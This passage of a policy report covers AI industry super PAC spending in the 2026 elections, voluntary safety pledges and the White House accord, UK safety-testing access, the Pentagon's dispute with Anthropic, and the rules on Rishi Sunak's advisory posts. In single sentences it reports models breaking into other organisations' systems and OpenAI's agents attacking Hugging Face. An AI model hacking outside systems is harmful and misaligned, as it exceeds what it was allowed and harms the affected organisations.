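Josh Vlasto, who works for the network, told City & State (2026) that Bores's legislation would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats". The network's advertisements instead accused Bores, who once worked for the data-analysis company Palantir, of making money from technology for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Bores says he left Palantir because of its ICE contracts. The network made this attack even though one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

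By June, ads for and against Bores were common on Manhattan television. Fortune (2026) describes a televised debate in which three of the five commercials in one break were about him. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. His supporters responded with an ad in which a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's big donors had created to destroy him.

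Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him. Two other super PACs also supported him, one funded by Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen and the other by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and a trading firm. Rogelberg puts the total at $27 million, of which $19 million was for Bores, while an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) puts spending by all AI and technology groups at more than $29 million.

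The two networks' $23 million is close to what Meta pays its lobbyists in a year, and about twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together would spend on federal lobbying in a year at their early 2026 rate. Most of the known money for the race came from rich individuals, and the companies did not draw on their lobbying budgets to pay for it.

Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with most of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race.

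The victory did not give the network a friendlier congressman. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. In the autumn he called for "aggressive federal regulation".

It is also unclear whether the advertisements caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that he had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Kathy Hochul, and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. The attacks also made Bores famous and brought him allies with more money than his attackers, so without the attacks he might have finished further behind.

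The campaign had mixed results as a warning to others. During the race, Bores told the Associated Press that the spending would deter other lawmakers, and he wrote that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI, according to Gizmodo. He had an obvious interest in making both claims. Afterwards, he told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

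The candidate Public First had spent money to support lost the primary, but the group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Leading the Future became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) suggests that this one primary may have forced the industry to take a less public role.

### The general election

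The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By late October they had put only $8.5 million into the general election, mostly in seats where one party was sure to win. Polls showed that public opinion had turned sharply against data centres, and ads from a group known for its AI money could hurt the candidate they were meant to help.

Spending on safe seats can be worthwhile. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge points out that a few friends in Congress who can block a bill may be as useful as a majority that can pass one. A member with a safe seat is also likely to stay in Congress for years. Some of Leading the Future's choices are harder to explain, such as $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

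The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The table shows the results for some of the candidates the two networks supported.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Spending | Result |
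|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000, against his opponent | Won |
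| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th District | Public First | $570,000 | Won |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th District | Public First | $263,000 | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th District | Public First | $1.5 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

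Party explains most of these results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that backed Democrats in close races would have looked successful whatever its advertisements were about. Gage makes the same point about two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. The groups attacked a total of ten candidates over AI, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost.

In October, Public First also gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco. With his and Lasher's wins, the new Congress will include at least two Democrats who campaigned for stricter AI rules.

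Voters were probably more interested in AI in November than in June, when it ranked 29th among 39 issues in one firm's poll. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which are better evidence than a poll because people were voting directly on the issue.

Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort", with the 2028 elections as the next test.

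### Why the published totals differ

AI super PACs' spending on the 2026 election has been reported as both $72.3 million and $79 million. Both figures come from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, and cover money spent for or against candidates for Congress. They exclude lobbying, state races and most spending by the nonprofits.

The lower figure is from the news site Transformer, which chose the committees it tracks, according to its *About This Tracker*. On 6 November, Transformer counted $27.9 million from groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger safeguards. The higher figure is from Molly White's tracker, which covers 68 House and Senate seats and uses its own list.

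Different lists only partly explain the gap. By December, White's tracker put Leading the Future's spending alone at $37.6 million, well above Transformer's November total for the whole industry side. Transformer had probably not yet recorded all of the network's late spending. The published figures for Graham vary similarly, from $3.2 million on Transformer's tracker in early November to $5.2 million on White's in December, while newspapers reported $4.8 million.

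On 1 December Transformer put spending by Public First's two party arms at $26.4 million. Adding White's figure for Leading the Future brings the two main networks' spending on candidates to about $64 million. Committees had until 3 December to report donations from the last weeks of the campaign. The trackers' pages from early December list donors only up to 30 September, so they do not show who paid for the final advertisements.

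The Campaign Legal Center's much larger figure, over $180 million, counts contributions rather than spending. It includes gifts to nonprofits from donors such as Anthropic, and money that recipients have not yet spent.

### The Delaware complaint and proposals for reform

Disclosure can also fail when a super PAC spends its money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog has complained that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. If a committee pays a shell company, which then pays the advertising firms, the public record may show only the shell company. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

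The FEC may not act on the complaint. It needs four votes to do so, and no more than three of its six members can belong to the same party, so it often deadlocks.

The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules, so the public can trace money to its original source, and stricter enforcement of the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates. Its most ambitious proposal is to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. That would require either the Supreme Court to reverse its own precedent or a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

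Opponents of spending limits argue on free-speech grounds that a cap on spending is a cap on speech, because nobody can reach millions of voters without spending money. The majority in *Citizens United* added that the government may not silence a speaker for being a corporation, and that spending without a candidate's cooperation does not corrupt the candidate. The American Civil Liberties Union, which is not usually seen as pro-business, supported the winning side. Limits could also protect sitting members of Congress, since an unknown challenger usually needs more advertising.

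The majority's reasoning is weakest in its view of corruption. A legislator who drops a bill because she fears a $10 million campaign against her has changed her behaviour without taking money or speaking to anyone. But the rules that allowed Think Big to attack Bores also allowed Public First to defend him, and a strict spending limit would have stopped both.

Disclosure rules are much easier to defend in court than spending limits. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld the disclosure rules at issue, because voters can judge a message better if they know who paid for it. Donors have some claim to privacy. In 1958 the Court protected the membership lists of the civil rights group NAACP in Alabama, where exposure had cost members their jobs and put them in physical danger. An investor who gives $25 million to influence AI law faces nothing comparable, and a rule that applied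 only to very large donations would keep ordinary members' names private.

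## Voluntary agreements, expert advice and government contracts

AI developers also influence regulation without asking for specific legal provisions. They promise safety measures before a law requires them, advise officials and give them early access to models, pay for policy research, and sell their products to the government. Most of this does not count as lobbying, and much of it is useful to the public.

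Policy staff who never register as lobbyists do much of the work. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) estimated that companies' policy teams in the United States are "very roughly" 13 times as large as their lobbying teams. They used the text of job listings to classify the roles of about 100 million workers across all industries, so the ratio at AI developers may be quite different.

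### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. The promises included letting outside experts test new models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

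*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so the grades are a better guide to openness than to safety. Disclosure still matters, because the public can't rely on commitments it has no way to check.

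At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

Some companies were late. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft framework at the deadline, and then missed its own date for a final version. In August 2025, 60 British politicians wrote an open letter, their only recourse, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March but did not publish safety information until weeks later. The company said it was honouring its commitments.

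### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026, after several developers admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies were also in Washington that day, but Microsoft did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it on the day of the signing.

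The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and auditing:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
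3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks and other large companies use similar arrangements. The weak point is that the auditor assesses the company's own controls, so if a company sets itself an easy test and carries it out properly, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls work. Unlike the Seoul commitments, none of the four layers commits a company to hold back a dangerous model.

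| | White House pledges, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Outside testing, protection of weights, labelling | A published safety framework | Four layers of controls and auditing |
| Promise to hold back a dangerous model | No | Yes, if risks exceed the company's own limits | Not in the four layers |
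| Legal force | None | None | None |

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports contrasting reactions. Amodei, who had called for an industry-wide slowdown earlier that month, stressed that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

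With the midterm elections five weeks away, Trump could use the accord to show voters that he had acted on AI safety, and the companies avoided new rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it.

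### Whether pledges delay laws or prepare them

Parts of the earlier pledges became law. Three months after the 2023 promises, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. California and the EU now expect large developers to have the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul, and Britain's Labour government planned in 2024 to make voluntary testing agreements compulsory. A pledge makes such laws easier to pass, because a company can hardly call something impossible after promising to do it. Anthropic used a version of this argument in favour of California's SB 53.

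The argument that pledges delay laws is based partly on what politicians say about them. *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Companies have also offered voluntary cooperation as an alternative to law, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it asked for relief from state rules. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

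It is hard to show that any pledge stopped a bill. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI in the three years after the 2023 pledges, but it has often failed to regulate technology companies that had made no pledges. The accord did not stop the Senate's work on a bill, at least at first, since negotiations were under way that same month.

The effect of a voluntary promise probably depends on whether the officials who receive it already want a law. California's legislators did, and the companies' frameworks gave them something to build on, whereas the accord gave Trump an alternative to a law he did not want. In both cases the companies wrote the first version of the rules, and a legislature that starts from existing practice may never consider a stricter rule. The next Congress will provide a better test. If the six companies support a law that makes the four layers compulsory, the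 accord will have prepared the way for it, but if they tell Congress that the accord makes a law unnecessary, the critics will have been right about its purpose.

### Britain's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Neither is legally binding. Anthropic agreed to explore how its Claude models could improve public services and to keep working with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres, to look for uses of its models in areas such as justice and education, and to share more technical information with the institute.

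These documents show that the government wants each company's investment, may buy its products and also wants to examine its models for dangers. In January 2026 it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job seekers on the government's website. Officials who are unhappy with a company's safety tests therefore have colleagues who need that company's goodwill. The campaign group Foxglove called the OpenAI memorandum "hopelessly vague". That criticism is fair, although a vague agreement at least leaves ministers free to regulate later.

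The memoranda do give the institute valuable access. Its staff can study models before release, which most outside researchers cannot do, and a company can fix a flaw they find before the public is exposed to it. But the institute had trouble getting this access from the start. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given it any early access, even though several had agreed at a summit hosted by Rishi Sunak five months earlier to allow government testing. Access later became routine for some companies, until September 2026.

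### The tests that Britain missed

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK's safety testing institute but had given access to similar American organisations (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time the institute had not taken part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Some in Britain feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

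Two weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American officials had tested them. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), a senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners got the models.

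If the official was right about the policy, Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because the US government wanted it to, though it may also have had its own reasons. Nobody has published enough to establish why, and the British government had no power to demand an explanation.

The American reason had some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each extra organisation with early access adds some risk of a leak. But the institute exists to find such dangers, and Britain's own systems need protecting too.

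The refusal over Mythos mattered more than it would have for a model sold to the public, which the institute could buy access to and test after release. Anthropic offers Mythos only to partners it chooses, so the institute did not have that option. It also lost the chance to get a flaw fixed before the partners started using the model, and ministers lost an independent opinion on one of the most capable hacking tools.

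On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give the institute early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Sharing is still voluntary, and another decision in Washington could end Britain's access. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can fine a developer that refuses access.

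### How officials come to depend on the companies

The British case is an extreme example of a common problem: companies hold most of the information officials need. The interview study by Wei and colleagues is still one of the few to ask insiders about it. Besides agenda-setting and direct advocacy, influence over academic research came up in ten of the 17 interviews, control of information in nine and influence over the media in seven. Interviewees said companies control information both by withholding it and by choosing what to release. For example, OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while companies readily share stories of responsible use.

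The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer and five researchers. Six interviews were with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups or funders, and four more were with people at European and British organisations. No interviewee worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The sample was not random, and the interviewers showed people a list of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, so a channel may have come up partly because it was on the list. The study also left out influence that benefits the public. The counts show which channels these experts worried about in early 2024, but not how much any channel changed a policy.

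*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract every source the comments cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than other commenters did in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. These findings don't fit one theory of capture, which predicts that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material.

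The result weakens the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but it is less informative about private meetings. The method also counts citations, so it would miss a company's description of its own unpublished tests, which may be what a regulator wants. Tran and colleagues also mention earlier work by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that suit the companies.

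Birhane and colleagues found much more evidence of industry influence, but in a different source, news articles. The articles dated from around four events between 2023 and 2025, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Three of the four events were international AI summits. Companies make announcements at summits and journalists quote them, which helps to explain why attempts to frame the debate were so common.

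### Who pays for policy research and staff

University researchers often need a company's computing power to study large models, which gives them a reason to choose questions useful to the company. A company can also fund people who already agree with it, so that their views get more attention without anyone having to change their opinion. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about a conversation at an academic conference with a small group of strong critics of corporate influence. A large share of them turned out to have been affiliated with Google DeepMind at some point.

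Private money also pays for some staff inside government. Congress has few staff with technical training, and some federal posts have no public funding. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI specialists in Senate offices through a fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no say over the fellows or where they worked. A former congressional staffer said in an interview that technical staff sometimes make an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This may be because the staff share the industry's outlook or can see which proposals would not work.

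Funders worried about AI risk do the same thing on a similar scale. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The funder had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank that helped prepare Biden's executive order on AI.

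Some researchers objected that these fellows would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from harms such as discrimination. Other critics pointed out that strict rules could help leading developers, and that the funder had ties to two of them. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Sacks has gone further and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

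Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies and that its fellows work for the offices that host them. RAND said that funders do not control its conclusions. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from them. That transfer answers the accusation of greed fairly well, but not the objection that a single wealthy donor can decide which experts a senator's office hears from every day. The same objection applies equally to the companies' fellowship. Neither group of critics has shown that a fellow changed a particular bill.

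Some research on capture also depends on such money. The interview study's lead author was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from unnamed "RAND supporters" funded the work. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and independent funding for AI research, which would most obviously come from public money.

### Selling to the government

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. The low prices saved taxpayers money for the first year. The companies benefited because thousands of officials would learn about AI by using their products, and agencies would find it inconvenient to switch when the price went up. Google, Meta and SpaceX also sponsored the government's launch of America.gov, an AI guide to federal services, on the morning of the accord, The Straits Times reports.

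A contract can also give the government power over a developer. An agency can set conditions without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and a company that relies on public contracts will think carefully before criticising the administration. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon is an extreme example of this power.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. It argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the military operates, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the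 law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Talks broke down in February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. The label can keep a company out of military contracts and other contractors' work for the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. If so, the dispute may have been as much about who had the final say as about the limits.

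Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

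The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, since all of them can change their models. It strengthens the government's position in negotiations with other suppliers, who now know that they could lose far more than one contract if they disagree over terms of use. Four days after the ruling, Amodei went to the White House to sign Trump's accord.

The government also depends on the developers. It could not remove Claude from its systems immediately and allowed up to six months to do so. Officials also need Anthropic's cooperation to learn what its newest models can do, and under the June executive order they ask for early access to them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes power moving from the companies to the government during the summer. That is right about who could use the new models, but the government still has no frontier model of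 its own, so replacing a developer would be much harder than punishing it.

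## The rules for former officials, and the decision on Rishi Sunak

Britain allows former ministers to work for companies they dealt with in office, but attaches conditions that mostly lapse two years after they leave government. On 9 October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then applied these rules, published its advice on Rishi Sunak's plans to become a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. It let him take both posts. Its main worry was that the companies might seem to gain unfair access to a government that had not yet decided how to regulate AI.

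### The risks the rules address

The Business Appointment Rules date from 1975, according to Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). For two years after leaving office, a former minister must seek advice on any job they want to take, paid or unpaid.

One risk is that the job is a reward for decisions the minister made in office. A minister who hopes to work for a company might favour it while still in office, even without an offer, if previous ministers have found jobs there. Conditions on the new job can't undo decisions already made, so the only real remedies are a delay or advice not to take the job.

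The minister may also know things the employer could use, such as a competitor's trade secrets or a policy the government has not announced. This information usually loses value with time.

The last risk is unfair access. A former minister knows which officials matter and can usually reach them. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Lobbying building a culture of openness and transparency* (2023) gives this "unique address book" as the reason for the two-year ban on lobbying. Access can stay useful much longer than secrets, because a friendship with a senior official outlasts changes in policy.

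The rules are also meant to protect former ministers from unfair suspicion, as the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) notes in his annual report. ACOBA therefore had to consider how an appointment would look to the public as well as what the former minister was likely to do, and much of its advice to Sunak concerns appearances.

### How the committee judged the Anthropic post

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post noted that Sunak had made AI a priority as prime minister, was "the driving force" behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched the AI Safety Institute. But he had met Anthropic only once in a small group, at a round table in May 2023 that Dario Amodei attended. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job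 as a reward, though it added that some of his policies could have benefited a company like Anthropic, directly or indirectly.

The Microsoft letter lists a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April 2023, exactly a month before the round table. This may be the round table itself with the wrong date. Even if it was a separate meeting, two group meetings would be weak evidence of a reward.

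The committee then considered what Sunak knew from his time in office. He had left 14 months earlier, the government had changed, AI had advanced, and the Cabinet Office could not identify any information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. The committee still thought it "hard to demonstrate" that everything he had learned was obsolete, so it gave weight to his assurance that he would not advise on specific UK policies.

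Such information loses its value quickly. At a meeting in February 2023, for example, OpenAI showed Sunak a model that could handle images as well as text, presumably GPT-4, which it released a month later. Knowing about that demonstration would have been useful to a competitor at the time, but it was worthless by September 2025.

The committee worried most about access. Anthropic has a significant interest in British policy, and the committee found "a reasonable concern" that hiring a former prime minister could be seen to offer it unfair access and influence. The committee considered this concern greater because of the continuing debate over how to regulate AI and the intense lobbying around the world. It wrote that if Sunak contacted the government on Anthropic's behalf about anything, the appearance of lobbying would be impossible to avoid.

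### Why an unsettled law matters

Once Parliament has passed a law, a well-placed contact can help a company mainly with how officials apply it. Before then, one conversation might affect which companies the law covers, or whether ministers introduce a bill at all, and such a change can benefit the company for years without further lobbying. In October 2025 the Labour government had still not decided what its promised AI law would contain, so a good contact was unusually valuable.

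The same uncertainty makes innocent contact look bad. Suppose Sunak had phoned a technology minister early in 2026 to discuss a conference. Outsiders could not have known whether the two also discussed the AI bill. If ministers had then delayed the bill again, for whatever reason, many people would have blamed the call. A ban on starting any contact avoids this problem, since nobody has to work out what was said.

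Sunak had led the Conservatives in an election against the ministers now in office, which probably made him a less influential contact than a former Labour minister would have been. The committee did not discuss this. He still knew many senior civil servants and had founded the institute that tests Anthropic's models.

### The conditions and the promises

ACOBA set five conditions for the Anthropic post:

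1. Sunak must not use or disclose privileged information from his time as a minister.
2. He must not lobby the UK government or its agencies for Anthropic, or use his contacts to influence policy or win funding for it.
3. He must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts that involve the government or relate directly to its work.
4. He may advise only on strategy, the economy and geopolitics, and not where this conflicts with his time as prime minister.
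5. He must not initiate any contact with the government or its agencies on Anthropic's behalf.

The last four applied for two years from the day he left office. The first has no end date.

Sunak told the committee that he would work with Anthropic's senior leaders as a kind of internal think tank and have no contact with the UK government. He also said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would keep his role separate from its lobbying, that other senior staff would deal with the government, and that it had internal procedures to enforce the conditions.

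Sunak promised to have no contact with the government, which went further than the fifth condition. That condition only stopped him from starting contact, so a minister could still have invited him to a meeting. The conditions also left him free to approach other governments, because the rules exist to protect the integrity of the British government. That freedom is useful to a company that needs decisions from the US government and the EU and has hired an adviser on geopolitics.

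The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Advice on how politics will affect technology can easily become advice on how governments will regulate it, and there is no public record of what a company's advisers tell its executives.

By giving away his pay, Sunak answers the charge that he was profiting from his time in office. This doesn't address the concern about access, because Anthropic gets the same adviser whoever receives the money. The current official guidance, *Business Appointment Rules*, reflects this by treating a job as paid even if the former minister donates the salary.

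### How the Microsoft post differed

Microsoft sells the British government a lot of software. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on this post puts public spending under an agreement with the company at £1.4 billion a year, although an annex gives about £9 billion over five years, or £1.8 billion a year. A former prime minister could therefore help Microsoft win contracts as well as influence policy. At the time, Anthropic had only a non-binding memorandum with the government.

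Sunak had also been closer to Microsoft. As prime minister he announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain, and he met its co-founder, Bill Gates, one to one. But his government passed a competition law that gave regulators new powers over large technology companies. The competition authority was due to consider in early 2026 whether to use those powers on Microsoft's cloud business. The law makes it less plausible that Microsoft was rewarding him, but it gave the company another reason to want a friend in government.

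ACOBA found no sign that Sunak had made decisions in the hope of getting this job. It again thought 14 months had reduced the value of his information, and named Microsoft among the large companies lobbying over AI regulation. The conditions were almost identical to those for the Anthropic job. The contracts made the third condition more important, but the committee did not add a new one.

In both cases the Cabinet Office had suggested barring Sunak from advising clients or investors he had significant dealings with as prime minister. Neither letter includes this as a separate condition, though the fourth condition might cover some of that advice.

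### Nine months of limits

Sunak left office in July 2024, so the four temporary conditions expired in July 2026. According to *Sunak, Rishi*, ACOBA's page of advice to him, both companies announced his appointment in October 2025. The conditions applied for only about nine months after the announcements.

This happened because the restrictions run for at most two years from the day a minister leaves office, not from the start of the new job. A minister who waits 23 months before taking a job faces restrictions for one month. In the 14 months after Sunak left office, his information became less valuable and more than half of the lobbying ban passed, but his access had not necessarily declined at the same rate.

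The British debate over AI law then became much more active. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the month the conditions ended, and in October the government sought powers to inspect AI companies. *Rishi Sunak banned from Company's AI despite Adviser Role* (Manga, 2026) still described Sunak as an Anthropic adviser that June, when the US order against foreign users had reportedly cut him off from the company's best models. If he kept the post, by the autumn the Business Appointment Rules no longer stopped him from lobbying ministers for Anthropic, though there is no public evidence that he did. He must still protect privileged information, and the House of Commons separately bans its members from paid lobbying.

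### Why ACOBA could not enforce its advice

ACOBA's advice had no legal force, and Eric Pickles, a former chair, called the committee "toothless". According to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*, the committee had limited powers to investigate, and could only make any breach it found public and report the facts to ministers.

The case of Lord Harrington, a former Conservative minister, shows what usually happened after a breach. ACOBA told him in 2021 that he had broken the rules by failing to seek advice. After a later spell in government he failed to seek advice again, and the committee's chair complained to a cabinet minister of "an unambiguous breach", according to Civil Service World's *Former Tory minister rapped for 'unambiguous' breach of post-government employment rules*. Harrington apologised and said he had miscalculated how long the rules applied to him. That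 may be true, but he would have had more reason to check if the rules had carried a real penalty.

*The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that the committee dealt with more than 370 cases in the year after the 2024 election, a record, and 235 in the next six months. It had little chance of finding out whether former ministers were keeping to the conditions it had set.

Bad publicity is still a penalty for people who care about their reputation. Matt Clifford gave up the chair of ARIA, a government research agency, within days of joining Anthropic in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). But publicity works only if somebody notices the problem, and an adviser's private call to a minister is much harder to notice than a new job.

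### The system since October 2025

The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025, four days after the Sunak letters came out. Thomas-Symonds (2025), then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, would advise former ministers. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees civil service recruitment, took over cases involving the most senior officials and political advisers.

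Under the new system, Magnus had considered 61 applications by the end of March 2026. He gave provisional advice within 20 working days on 98% of the applications that arrived after the change. Low-risk jobs, such as unpaid or academic posts, go through a shorter process.

The guidance is also clearer about lobbying. Former ministers are lobbying if they ask officials for a meeting or make an introduction for an employer, but usually not if they accept the government's invitation to a round table. This makes part of Sunak's fifth condition a standard rule.

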